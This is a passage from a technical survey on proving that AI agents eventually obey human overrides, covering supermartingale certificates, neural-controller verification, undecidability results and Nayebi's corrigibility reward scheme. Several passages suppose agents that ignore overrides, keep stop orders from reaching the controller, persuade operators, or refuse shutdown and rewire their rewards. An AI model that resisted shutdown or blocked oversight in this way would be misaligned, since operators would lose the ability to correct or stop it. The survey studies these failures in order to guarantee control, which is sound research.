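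### Finding a certificate automatically

Abate and colleagues also describe a program that finds V, and a controller to go with it. In their worked example, a number x starts at 100. At each step the controller multiplies it by κ, and random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 is added. The number must settle between −1 and 1 without ever falling below −1, and the program has to choose κ. It proceeds as follows:

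1. Translate the formula into a deterministic Streett automaton and combine it with the system.
2. Choose a template with unknown coefficients. Here V is αx + β, with different coefficients for each automaton state, and linear inequalities describe an invariant region.
3. Work out the expected next value of V from the system's equation. The noise averages zero, so this is ακx + β, with the coefficients of the next automaton state.
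4. Write the three conditions, together with those for the invariant, as claims about every x in the region.
5. Remove "for every x" with Farkas' lemma, which turns each claim into the existence of a few non-negative multipliers.
6. Ask an SMT solver for values of all the unknowns.

One solution is κ = 0.5, with V = x + 1 until the number has settled and V = 0 afterwards. At the first step, V falls from 101 to an expected 51. The fall is smallest at x = 1, from 2 to 1.5, so ε = 0.5 works. The invariant shows that x never drops below −0.2.

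If a linear certificate with this template exists, the method is guaranteed to find one given enough time. If the search fails, a certificate of another form may still exist.

The prototype handled 11 small tasks in 0.09 to 28.93 seconds each. Most were random walks or variants of a heated room whose only variable is the temperature. For one room, the program took about four seconds to find a controller that eventually keeps the temperature within 3 degrees of its target and to prove that it does. For another, finding the controller and the invariant together took 28.58 seconds. A similar task took 4.64 seconds with a shield that already kept the temperature below the safety limit, because the program only had to handle liveness.

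### Compliance with a probability below 1

The declining agent complies with probability one half, so an almost-sure certificate, which proves compliance with probability 1, cannot apply to it. In spring 2025, two groups independently published certificates for probabilities below 1, and each presents its own as the first for omega-regular properties.

*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) divides the proof into two parts. The first part is a set of states I and a function V₀ that is never negative, is at least 1 outside I, and does not increase in expectation at any step from inside I. The chance of ever leaving I is then at most the starting value of V₀, since a higher chance would push the expected value of V₀ above its starting value. The second part is a Streett supermartingale whose conditions must hold only inside I. Together, the two parts prove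 that the property holds with probability at least 1 minus the starting value of V₀.

The method works well on the declining agent. Pick a limit K, and let I contain the stopped state and every visit before visit K. At visit k, use

V₀ = k(K+1) / (K(k+1)),

with V₀ = 0 once the agent has stopped and V₀ = 1 from visit K onwards. For the second part, K − k falls by at least 1 at every visit inside I. V₀ starts at (K+1)/(2K), so K = 10 proves that the agent complies with probability at least 45 per cent, and K = 100 raises this to 49.5 per cent. An upper bound comes from certifying the opposite property. The function that is 1/(k+1) at visit k and 1 after stopping proves that the agent complies with probability at most one half.

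The same construction helps with the agent that yields with probability 1/(k+1), which has no ranking supermartingale. V₀ = k/K works, and setting K = 1,000 proves that the agent complies with probability at least 99.9 per cent.

Abate and colleagues prove that a suitable set I always exists for a lower bound arbitrarily close to the true probability, and for the exact probability if the system has finitely many states. But the almost-sure part may not exist in the required form, and finding either part remains a practical problem.

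Their main example could describe an agent with a queue of ten tool calls that gains a call with probability 51 per cent at each step and otherwise finishes one. It stops if the queue ever empties, which happens with probability 67.03 per cent. Their program searched for lower bounds using polynomials of increasing degree:

| Degree | Proven range for the probability | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.0–67.1% | 8.64 s |
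| 3 | 54.5–67.1% | 9.87 s |
| 4 | 60.1–67.1% | 24.02 s |
| 5 | 62.1–67.1% | 88.17 s |

A certificate written by hand with an exponential function instead of the polynomial gives a lower bound of 67.02 per cent. So the lower bounds are loose because of the templates, and the time needed to tighten them rises quickly even for a system with one variable.

*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses a different automaton, which may be nondeterministic at first but must eventually become deterministic. The certificate has a safety function and a liveness function. The safety function starts at or below a negative number η and must be at least zero in hopeless states, from which the automaton can no longer accept. While it is below zero, it falls by at least ε per step on average, and each change lies within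 an interval of width M. The chance of reaching a hopeless state is then at most e^(8ηε/M²). In the paper's example, η = −8, ε = 5/32 and M = 1, which gives e^(−10), or about 0.005 per cent. The liveness function ensures that any run that avoids the hopeless states keeps returning to accepting ones.

Henzinger and colleagues tested 11 tasks on a laptop. All were random walks with one variable, and in five the program also had to find a controller. It proved a probability of 99.99 per cent for each task, in 0.35 to 172.28 seconds. The exponential bound suits systems like these, which rarely fail. It would be less useful for an agent that ignores a third of its overrides. Henzinger and colleagues also point out that a true property may have no certificate of their kind, partly because ranking supermartingales exist only when the average delay is finite.

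### Value functions as certificates

All of these methods use a solver to search for the certificate, and the search becomes slow as systems grow. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can produce a certificate as a by-product. Reinforcement learning algorithms estimate a policy's value function, which gives the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

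One way to certify the response property is to assign a reward of 1 to every state without an unanswered override and 0 to all others. The value of a state is then at most 1/(1 − γ), the total discounted reward from earning 1 at every step. The difference between this maximum and a state's value is a Streett supermartingale if the policy complies with probability 1 and a single upper limit on its average delay holds for every state.

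For the agent with p = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the maximum is 100. The shortfall is about 66.7 in P, about 67.0 in T, and 0 once the agent has stopped for good. From either P or T, it falls by about 0.33 per step on average. These values differ from 100 and 100.5, but the same conclusion follows from them.

For some properties, this reward design requires the designer to know the states after which the policy will never visit A or B again. A second design avoids this by penalising states in A and rewarding states in B. The ratio of reward to penalty must be large enough, and the minimum depends on the average delay.

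Abate and colleagues tested both designs on a 20-by-20 grid, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and sideways otherwise. For each of eight specifications, they took one policy that satisfied it almost surely and one that didn't. The certificate check accepted all the good policies and rejected all the bad ones. The model checker PRISM confirmed the results, finding that the bad policies satisfied their specifications with probabilities between 2 and 83 per cent.

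The experiment supports the theorem but doesn't show that the method scales. The researchers computed the value functions exactly, by solving linear equations with known probabilities, so nothing was learned from data. PRISM can also check a grid of this size without a certificate. The method would be most useful for continuous systems, where a neural network has to approximate the value function, but the researchers leave those experiments for later. An approximate value function may fail the conditions by a small margin even if the policy complies.

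### Letting the function go negative

Relaxing the rule that V can't be negative also makes the search easier. A program that subtracts from x until x < 0 has the obvious rank x, which is linear but goes negative at the end. The non-negative version, max(x + 1, 0), isn't linear, so a search through linear functions misses it.

For random programs, this relaxation can prove false claims. In *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification*, Takisaka, Qing and Zhang (2026) discuss a program whose chance of stopping shrinks every round and whose overall probability of stopping is at most one half. A function that is zero until the program stops and very negative afterwards falls by 1 per round on average. The same construction works for the declining agent. Let V be 0 at every visit and −(k+1)² if the agent stops at visit k. The agent stops there with probability 1/(k+1)²,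 so V falls by exactly 1 on average and passes as a certificate, even though the agent has a one-half probability of never stopping.

Takisaka and colleagues prove that negative values are still safe under restrictions that many search programs already obey. V must be a polynomial, and it is enough for the program being verified to draw its random numbers from bounded ranges. The false certificate above relies on a coin whose bias changes from round to round, but many tools allow only coins with a fixed bias.

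On 170 synthetic programs, allowing negative values raised the share of successful proofs by 20.0 to 23.5 percentage points (34 to 40 programs) over a method that forbids negative values. The proofs themselves are no stronger than before.

### The transition model behind every certificate

All of these certificates depend on the expected next value of V, and computing it requires the probabilities of the system's moves. This is still true when the certificate is a trained neural network. Alessandro Abate, Mirco Giacobbe and others have worked on these "neural proofs" for random systems, starting with termination in 2021 and later adding bounds on the probability of reaching a goal. Other groups have trained certificates for stability. According to Abate and colleagues, as of May 2026 no method had learned supermartingale certificates from data for the full class of omega-regular properties.

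Training starts from sampled states. For each one, the program estimates the expected next value by averaging the network's output over several possible next states, then adjusts the weights if that estimate isn't far enough below the current value. A separate checker covers the whole region. It uses the model to compute the expected next value, or an upper bound on it, and adds any state that breaks a condition to the training data.

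A single move on which V rises is enough to reject a circuit's certificate. In a random system, V may rise on most moves even under a valid certificate, so one observed move can't show whether the certificate is valid. The samples help the network find a good candidate, but proving that the candidate is valid requires the model.

The model doesn't have to be exact. The certificate computed for p = 0.01 has V(P) = 100 and V(T) = 100.5. If the agent actually yields with probability 0.006, the expected next value from P is about 99.9, so V still falls and the agent still complies almost surely. If the probability is 0.004, the expected next value is about 100.1, so V rises and the certificate no longer proves compliance. To use this certificate, the engineer only needs to know that p is above roughly half a per cent.

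An engineer can write down such a model for a heated room and measure its parameters, but nobody has a formula for the probability that a language-model agent yields in each context. The state would have to include the whole context, because an earlier refusal that stays there may make the next one more likely, and the agent could then behave like the declining one even with frozen weights. The proof therefore needs a lower bound on p in every context the agent can reach with an override pending. Trials estimate the average of p over the tested contexts, which can be much higher than its lowest value. An agent that always yields in 99 per cent of contexts and never in the rest averages 99 per cent, but it will never comply if it stays in a context where it never yields.

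## Proofs about neural-network controllers

The missing lower bound on p is a claim about every context the agent can reach, including those no trial covered. Network verifiers are programs that prove this kind of claim about trained neural networks. Researchers have used them to prove liveness properties of a few small controllers, such as one that sets the sending rate of an internet connection.

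### What a network verifier checks

A controller runs in a closed loop. The network takes the current state as a list of numbers and outputs an action, the environment responds, and the new state becomes the network's next input. Proving anything about the loop requires the network's weights and a model of the environment. Together they define a transition system, which can move from state x to state x′ if the network's action in x and some possible response of the environment lead to x′.

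A query to the verifier consists of a precondition on the network's inputs and the negation of the goal for its outputs. Suppose the goal is that a vehicle's controller brakes whenever an obstacle is less than 10 metres away. The precondition is "distance below 10" and the negated goal is "the output is not a braking command". The verifier searches for an input that meets both, which would be a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the goal holds for all of the infinitely many inputs that satisfy the precondition.

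This is possible because most of these networks consist of ReLU neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it either outputs 0 (off) or passes z on unchanged (on). Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear function and the query is easy. But 48 neurons have 2⁴⁸ on-off combinations, or about 281 trillion. Verifiers can usually rule out most of them early, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

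Proving a claim about five decisions in a row is much harder than proving one about a single decision, because it needs five copies of the network, linked by the environment model. Five copies of a 48-neuron network have 240 neurons, and the number of combinations of active and inactive neurons has 73 digits. A liveness property concerns infinitely many decisions, so copying alone can never prove it.

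### Aurora and k-induction

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) gets around this with k-induction, which it implements in a tool named whiRL 2.0. The paper's main example is Aurora, a neural network that decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. Aurora's 30 inputs are three statistics for each of its last ten decisions: whether delays are growing, how the delay compares with the shortest one so far, and how the sending rate compares with the rate at which data arrive. The network has one hidden layer of 48 neurons and one output, and a positive output means "send faster".

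The liveness property is that if network conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually raises its sending rate. Call a state good if the output is positive. A run that violates the property has only finitely many good states, so it contains k non-good states in a row for every k. The tool therefore checks whether such a stretch can exist at all:

∃ x₁, …, x_k: T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(x_{k−1}, x_k) ∧ ¬good(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬good(x_k).

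Here T(x, x′) means that the system can move from x to x′. The stretch may begin in any state, even one the system never reaches. If the verifier proves that no stretch of length k exists, the liveness property holds.

If the verifier finds a stretch, the result is inconclusive, because the stretch may begin in an unreachable state or the state after it may be good. The tool then raises k by one and tries again, alternating these attempts with searches for real violations from the starting states. To keep the search manageable, it uses the fact that consecutive inputs share nine of their ten sets of measurements.

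For excellent conditions, the proof succeeded with k = 2 within a few seconds. Amir and colleagues also proved that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if conditions stay poor, which needed k = 5 and about 4.5 hours on a six-core desktop computer. The formal definition of "poor" covers only the case in which the sender transmits data at least twice as fast as it arrives while delays stay short, so the proof does not cover congestion with long delays.

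Both proofs establish a deadline, which is stronger than liveness. If k non-good states can never occur in a row, every k consecutive decisions include a good one. In excellent conditions, Aurora raises its rate at least once in every two decisions. This is a safety property, which two log entries could refute. No shorter deadline is possible, because earlier work found that Aurora sometimes lowers its rate in excellent conditions.

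The method therefore can't prove liveness for a system without a deadline, such as the agent with a queue of unknown length, however large k is. This restriction doesn't affect Aurora's first property, because the inputs lie in a closed, bounded range, the output varies continuously with them, and every state counts as a starting state. Under these conditions, if there were non-good stretches of every length, a standard compactness argument would show that there is also an infinite one, and the liveness property would be false. So if the property is true, the method can prove it with some k, although the verifier may run out of time first.

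### Two proofs that aren't about liveness

Amir and colleagues also applied whiRL 2.0 to Pensieve, which picks the resolution of the next piece of a streamed video, and DeepRM, which assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs.

| System | Proven claim | k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | eventually raises its rate if conditions stay excellent | 2 | seconds |
| Aurora | eventually lowers its rate if conditions stay poor | 5 | 4.5 hours |
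| Pensieve | doesn't pick the highest resolution when downloads are slow | 1 | 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | prefers starting the second job to waiting if all queued jobs are identical | none | seconds |

Every video ends, so all of Pensieve's properties are safety properties. Its proof assumes that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

The DeepRM result proves that the network has a fault. It ranks starting the second job above waiting even when no processor or memory is free and it should therefore wait. The previous version of the tool had found individual examples of this, which could have been rare exceptions, but the proof shows that the fault is general.

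A proof about one trained network doesn't carry over to another, even if both were trained on the same data. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora until they all earned a similar reward, then looked for the conditions under which each copy would wrongly keep its rate up. These conditions depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent measurements in some copies and on the absolute size of the measurements in others, a difference that couldn't be seen in the training scores.

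### Docking a spacecraft by getting closer or slower

Two studies from 2024 concern a small spacecraft that has to dock with a larger one. The state is the small craft's position and velocity in two dimensions, and the network sets the thrust in each direction. Standard equations for relative motion in orbit give the next state. The craft has arrived when it enters a square with 0.7-metre sides around its target.

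The obvious ranking function is the distance to the target, but it doesn't always fall, since the craft may first have to brake and turn round. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, therefore used k-induction to prove a weaker property. For every state in the range they checked, there is a k such that after k steps either the distance or the speed has fallen by more than some fixed ε. (They measure both as sums of absolute values, which keeps the query piecewise linear.)

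This forces the craft to get closer to its target at some point. If it never did, its speed would have to fall by more than ε again and again. With a starting speed of 0.2 metres per second and an ε of 0.01, for example, the speed would be negative after 20 such falls, which is impossible.

It doesn't force the craft to arrive. Imagine a craft that alternates for ever between two states:

- 10 metres away at 0.1 metres per second
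- 9 metres away at 0.2 metres per second

The distance falls as the craft moves from the first state to the second, and the speed falls as it returns to the first. The property holds with k = 1, but the craft never docks, because each quantity can rise while the other falls.

Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that their property doesn't guarantee arrival. They propose adding a second one in future work, under which a craft that takes a step closer to the target must be closer by more than ε within some number of steps. As they write the formula, this still doesn't guarantee arrival, because the alternating craft satisfies it too. Its step from 10 metres brings it a full metre closer, and its step from 9 metres takes it away from the target, so the condition doesn't apply. A proof of arrival would have to show that each new minimum distance is followed by another that is lower by at least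 some fixed amount.

The checked range covers positions up to 25 metres from the target in each direction and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second. The researchers divided it into 25 regions and split a region further whenever the verifier ran out of time, which produced 71 regions. The property held in all of them. The required k ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. The median verification time was under two seconds, but the slowest region took 72 minutes, and the regions near the target were the hardest. The argument for progress also depends on the craft staying inside the checked range, which the property doesn't guarantee.

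These results are for a controller the researchers had redesigned to be easier to verify. The original had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Verification was slow, and in many regions the verifier found counterexamples for every k they tried. In one counterexample, the craft moved steadily away from its target and turned round only after many steps. The new controller has two layers of 20 neurons, and its training reward uses the same measure of distance as the proof. With it, the craft flies almost straight to the target from the same starting point.

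Several other methods failed even on the small controller. One divided the state space into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another if the craft could make that move. The resulting graph contained loops, and finer cells only led to longer loops. As with the merged queue lengths earlier, such a loop blocks the proof even if no real flight follows it.

### A certificate that proves arrival

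The companion study does prove arrival. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, trained a second network alongside the controller. It assigns a number V to each state and serves as a "reach-while-avoid" certificate, which proves that the craft reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states on the way. For some numbers α > β and ε > 0, it must meet three conditions:

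- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

V starts at β or below and keeps falling until the craft reaches the goal, so V never climbs to α and the craft never enters an unsafe state. V can't fall for ever, because a computer represents only finitely many numbers, so the craft must eventually reach the goal. In this study, a state is unsafe if the craft is too fast for its distance from the target or has drifted out of the permitted area, so the proof also shows that the craft stays within the checked range.

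Each condition involves only one step, so the verifier needs one copy of the controller and two of the certificate, however long the flight takes. Similar controllers took at least 50 steps on average to dock, so using a separate copy of the network for each step would have been impractical.

Training alternates with verification, as it did for the neural ranking functions, but here the program adjusts both the controller and the certificate. The controller has two layers of 20 neurons, and the certificate has two layers of 30.

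In this basic form, the method succeeded in only one of 25 attempts. The researchers tried five starting areas, extending from 1 to 5 metres around the target in each direction, with five attempts for each area and a limit of 12 hours per attempt. The successful attempt was for the smallest area.

Two changes helped. The first was to set V by hand in goal states and unsafe states, so the network had to learn only the values in between. This extended the method to 3 metres, though only two of five attempts at that size succeeded. All attempts at 4 and 5 metres ran out of time.

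The second was to chain several controllers together. The first covers starting points within 3 metres, and the next four extend this to 5, 7, 9 and 11 metres. Each new controller only has to bring the craft into the area where the previous certificate applies, and then the previous controller takes over. Mandal and colleagues obtained a proof for 11 metres in about 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five attempts at each stage, so a single attempt at each would probably take longer.

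The certificate also implies a deadline, but it is too long to be useful. In the experiments, β was 1 and ε was one ten-millionth. If the lowest value of V is −10, the value the researchers gave goal states, V could take up to 110 million steps to reach it. The small ε also leaves little margin for disturbances such as sensor errors or uneven thrust, which the model omits. A disturbance that raised V by more than ε at every step could cancel the guaranteed decrease.

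### Newer work

Research from 2026 handles disturbances and larger networks, but it moves away from liveness. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, study controllers that must reach a goal within a fixed number of steps, whatever disturbance occurs within given limits. Their method works from both ends:

1. Starting from the initial states, compute a set that contains every state the system could be in after F steps.
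2. Working backwards from the goal, compute a set of states from which the system is certain to be in the goal B steps later.
3. Check that the first set lies inside the second. If it does, every run reaches the goal in F + B steps.

The first set may be too large and the second too small without invalidating the proof. Most of the steps go forwards, because backward steps take more computation: it is hard to work out which inputs make a network produce a given output. For a simplified car with a horizon of 50 steps, Akinwande and colleagues used 47 forward steps and 3 backward ones. Another benchmark, a cart, has a horizon of 20 steps, and the largest model is an aircraft with six state variables. They report that combining the two directions improves on forward analysis alone. Since the horizon is fixed, this kind of proof again shows that the system meets a deadline.

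*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, by Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), compares what a network does in two similar states. One of their properties for Pensieve is that a slightly faster connection must not make it choose a much lower resolution. These properties concern single decisions, and a network that always outputs the same action satisfies all of them, so they can't replace a liveness proof. But the results show how large a network current verifiers can handle. A version of Pensieve with 27,142 parameters earned nearly the same reward during training as the largest version, which has 103,174, and left about 45 per cent fewer queries undecided after the ten-minute limit.

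The range of inputs mattered as much as the size of the network. For a version of Aurora with nine inputs, three different verifiers proved all three properties when each input was confined to 70 per cent of its range. Those proofs covered only about 4 per cent of the possible input combinations, because the limit applied to all nine inputs at once. Over the full range, one verifier found violations of all three properties, and the other two ran out of time.

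In one drastic violation, a network that divides radio capacity between groups of users raised one group's share from 3 of 30 blocks to 29 when its inputs changed by 0.001. Zangooei and colleagues also checked Pensieve at several points during training, and some queries that were safe at one point were unsafe later.

### The distance to language models

The table lists the largest case from each line of work. The parameter counts in the first three rows follow from the layer sizes.

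| Work | Size | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, k-induction | about 1,500 parameters | 5 in a row, which implies liveness |
| Docking, k-induction | about 560 parameters | 12 in a row, without arrival |
| Docking, certificates | about 560 parameters per controller | no limit |
| FABRIC | up to six state variables | 50 |
| Symbolic properties | 103,174 parameters | 1 |

The open language model gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters, over a million times as many as the largest network in the table and nearly 80 million times as many as the version of Aurora with the liveness proofs. A language model runs its network once for every token, so a 1,000-token reply takes 1,000 passes, and the agent may not have made a tool call by then. Certificates avoid repeated copies of the network, but they still need an exact query about the whole controller.

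Better solvers alone wouldn't close the gap. Aurora's inputs are a few measurements with clear meanings, so three numerical ranges are enough to define "excellent conditions", but nobody can define "the user has asked the agent to stop" as a range of token values. Language models also rely on softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. Zangooei and colleagues note that existing verifiers have difficulty encoding softmax because it isn't piecewise linear. Even a much smaller departure from the standard design can cause problems. One of the three verifiers couldn't handle Pensieve because Pensieve splits its inputs into groups before processing them.

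These methods therefore don't yet seem able to prove that a current language model eventually complies. They suit small networks that do one well-defined job.

### Adding a human operator

None of these results concerns a human command. The closest is Aurora's second property, which has the form of a response property. Its trigger is a measurement of lasting data loss rather than a human override, and the required response is a lower sending rate rather than compliance.

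Proving that a system like the docking craft eventually obeys an order looks feasible. An engineer could add a fifth input that is 1 while an operator is ordering the craft to hold its position, and retrain the network to slow the craft when that input is 1. The goal states would be those with a speed close to zero, and the certificate's value would have to fall at every step while the order stands and the craft is still moving too fast.

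The environment model then has to include the operator. For the response property, a crude model is enough:

- The operator may give the order at any step, in any state of the craft.
- The order stands until the craft has complied.
- If the order can arrive late, the model includes every possible delay up to some limit.

The proof covers every moment an order could come, so the model doesn't have to predict when the operator will intervene. If operators can withdraw an order partway through, the engineer has to decide whether the craft must still comply, and the state needs an extra variable to record the withdrawal.

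Under this model, a controller that keeps orders from arriving still satisfies the response property vacuously. To exclude such a controller, the engineer would have to add the radio link and the operator's information to the state, and model how the controller's actions change them. Physics has equations for a spacecraft's motion, but there are no comparable ones for how a person responds to a persuasive agent. A cautious engineer would let the modelled operator believe whatever the agent tells them, and then prove that a working route to the stop command remains.

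## Theorems about arbitrary agents and their incentives

Each of the controller proofs concerns one small network with known weights. No program can always determine from an agent's code whether the agent obeys overrides, although a company that hosts other people's agents would prefer to have one. Eventual obedience is even harder to verify than the claim that an agent never does something forbidden.

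### Degrees of undecidability

A problem is undecidable if no program answers it correctly in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever finishes on a given input.

No program can decide, for every agent, whether the agent will ever delete the backups. For any program P, we can build an agent that runs P step by step and then deletes the backups if P finishes. This agent never deletes the backups exactly when P runs forever, so a program that could decide the question for every agent would also solve the halting problem. If the claim that an agent never deletes the backups is false, we can still refute it by running the agent until it deletes them, which takes a finite number of steps.

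For eventual obedience, suppose the agent counts the steps until an override arrives, runs P on that number n, and stops when P finishes. It obeys every override if and only if P halts on every input. Waiting can no longer establish either answer, because an unanswered override may still be answered, and there are infinitely many other moments at which one could arrive. Even an imaginary machine that solves the halting problem couldn't decide whether the agent obeys every override. It could check n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would find any override that the agent ignores, but it would never finish confirming that there is none.

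Fairness makes the problem even harder. Suppose after an override the agent builds a list of numbers and stops as soon as a fixed test rejects the list. To choose each number, it starts at 0 and repeatedly either adds 1 or appends the current number to the list. Weak fairness for appending means that it can't add 1 forever without appending. The agent then stops on every fair run if and only if every infinite list has a finite beginning that the test rejects.

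Settling that requires ruling out infinite lists, which can't be checked one after another like the numbers 0, 1, 2. Suppose a second imaginary machine solves the halting problem for programs that consult the first, a third does so for programs that consult the second, and so on. No machine in this series can decide termination under fairness for all programs. David Harel studied such "highly undecidable" problems in his 1986 paper *Effective transformations on infinite trees, with applications to high undecidability*.

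The first three rows of the table assume that the code fixes the agent's every step.

| Claim about an arbitrary agent | What a finite run can do | Equally hard question |
|---|---|---|
| It never does X | refute it | Does a program run for ever? |
| It eventually obeys one given override | confirm it | Does a program halt on one input? |
| It eventually obeys every override | neither | Does a program halt on every input? |
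| It does so on every fair run | neither | Is a tree free of infinite paths, if each node may have no branches, a few or infinitely many? |

These results don't contradict the earlier proofs. Undecidability rules out a single method that works for all programs, but the agent with a queue of unknown length has a ranking proof of a few lines, even though it has infinitely many states. A verifier can return "don't know", and an operator can refuse to run any agent that gets this result. The Linux kernel does this with small programs that users load into it, rejecting any that its verifier can't show will finish. Some harmless programs fail this check, and their developers rewrite them. An engineer who designs an agent to be verifiable, for example by making it close its queue when an override arrives, avoids the hard cases.

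### A single reward and its temptations

Another way to get general results is to assume something about what the agent wants. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first proves that a simple kind of agent can't be corrigible. The agent maximises the discounted sum of its future rewards, with discount factor γ. It has two special actions:

- *Off* shuts the agent down and earns 0 from then on.
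- *Rewire* replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine one.

Some disastrous states also carry a positive reward by mistake. Continuing is worth more than 0 if the agent can expect any positive reward, so it doesn't choose *off*. *Rewire* is worth more than any honest course of action, so the agent takes it whenever it can. If the way to a large reward leads through a disaster, the agent goes through the disaster. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function meets all the corrigibility conditions of Soares and colleagues in every environment of this kind.

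The proposed alternative scores the agent on five separate criteria and adds the scores with different weights. The basic version has one round, in which the agent sees part of the situation and may send the human a message. It then acts, switches itself off, or waits for approval. If it waits, the human answers "on" or "off".

| Part | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting unasked or switching itself off | α₁ = 10 |
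| Switch access | minus the change in the estimated chance that the off switch works | α₂ = 8 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | α₃ = 6 |
| Low impact | minus the average change in a set of other measures | α₄ = 5 |
| Task | usefulness, from −B to B | α₅ = 1 |

The weights have to satisfy three inequalities, where c_min is the mildest penalty that the low-impact part can give. Nayebi gives no numerical weights, but with B = 1 and c_min = −0.5, the example weights in the table pass all three:

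- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅, which is 10 > 6 + 2.5 + 1 = 9.5.
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅, which is 6 > 2.5 + 1 = 3.5.
- α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)α₅, which is 5 > 4.

Nayebi proves that under these conditions every optimal assistant waits, tells the truth and minimizes its impact, and only then pursues its task. In the example, waiting always scores at least one point more than acting unasked. The lowest score for waiting is 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, when the assistant also lies, has the largest impact and fails its task. The highest score for acting unasked is −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, when the assistant's messages are true, it has no impact and it does its task perfectly.

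The theorem shows only that the assistant always gives the human the chance to say "off". If the human says it, the assistant stops in the same round, as with the *kill* move in the four-state model, but this is a rule of the game, not a result of the theorem.

Splitting the reward into five parts does not avoid the earlier impossibility result either, because the weighted sum is still a single number. The assistant would take a *rewire* action if one gave it a higher total than any it could get honestly. The design avoids this only because the game has no such action.

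### Imperfect learning over many rounds

A trained assistant would have only estimates of the five scores and wouldn't maximise them perfectly. For one round, Nayebi bounds the chance that it acts unasked, lies or has an avoidable impact by

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model).

Here ε_model is the largest error in the estimated total score, and ε_ctrl is how far the assistant's average score falls short of the best possible. Each Δ is the margin by which good behaviour outscores one of the three kinds of failure. For the example weights the margins are 1, 5 and 0.5, so the first bracket is 3.2. If ε_model and ε_ctrl are both 0.01, a small fraction of the total score's 47-point range, the bound is still 16 per cent. With these weights, the score estimates therefore need to be very accurate.

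Over many rounds the conditions become severe. Skipping one request for approval might bring large gains later, so each margin must exceed everything the later rounds could add:

Δ > 2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) γ/(1 − γ).

The weights in the bracket add up to 30 and the smallest margin is 0.5, so γ must be below 1/121. Other weights help only a little, because the margins depend on the weights in a way that always keeps the bracket more than five times the smallest margin, so γ must still be below 1/11. An agent with so low a discount factor hardly looks beyond its next step. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ up to 1/3 in the best case, but the calculation behind this figure raises one weight at a time, and each increase makes the other two conditions harder to meet. For larger γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards but states no theorem for that case.

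The bound on failure over T rounds also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1). For any permitted γ, this factor is over 2.5 billion after ten rounds, so the bound is uninformative unless the errors are tiny.

Two other guarantees are also weak. The first limits the chance that a meter of lost human control, which runs from 0 to 1, comes close to 1. Even for an assistant that commits none of the failures, the limit is 99.5 per cent over 100 rounds. The second is that the human benefits on net, but Nayebi's condition for it requires every safe round to be worth at least B. Since no round can be worth more than B, every safe round must be worth exactly B, and the formula then permits no error.

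According to the paper's abstract, the guarantee survives if training keeps the mean-squared error small, but the theorem assumes a stronger condition, that the error is limited in every possible history. An estimate with a small average error can still be badly wrong in one rare situation, and an agent that maximises the estimate has a reason to seek out that situation. Nayebi suggests building the parts from signals that current language models offer, such as the probability of a stop token for deference and fact-checking tests for truthfulness. Measuring these on a test set gives an average error, which does not establish the limit the theorem needs. This gap resembles the one between an average probability of yielding and a lower bound on that probability in every context.

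### Checking an agent that someone has modified

An attacker could overwrite the five parts, so Nayebi also asks whether anyone can check an arbitrary modified agent. Nobody can, for the same reason as with the backups. Judging an agent that misbehaves exactly if P halts would require solving the halting problem. The problem remains undecidable even with help from oversight schemes such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. (The paper places the set of agents that misbehave at some point at level Π_{k+1} of the usual hierarchy, but its proof places the set of agents that never misbehave there.) Because a finite run can show misbehaviour here, this is the easiest of the undecidable problems above. Checking eventual obedience to every override would be one level harder.

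Nayebi considers it unlikely that people will use only agents that are easy to verify, and limits the checking time instead. The verifier picks a number of steps H, repeatedly simulates the agent for that many steps, adds noise for privacy and averages the results. It outputs "safe" if the estimated rate of violations is below one quarter. This takes randomised polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows moderately with the size of the agent and that the answer has a small, controllable probability of being wrong by chance.

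The procedure establishes less than the proposition claims. Nayebi defines an agent as safe if its probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero, but an agent that violates in a tenth of its runs would normally pass the test. Taking more samples wouldn't solve this, because an agent could draw 100 random bits and misbehave for only one combination, which no feasible number of runs would reveal. If another method could always recognise a probability of exactly zero in randomised polynomial time, it could also quickly determine whether a logical formula can be satisfied, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

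The finite horizon also replaces "eventually" with a deadline, so the result concerns a safety property. Within H steps, a verifier can check bounded response if the override comes early enough to leave k steps for the system to respond, but it cannot check the response property itself.

### Learning without learning to avoid the button

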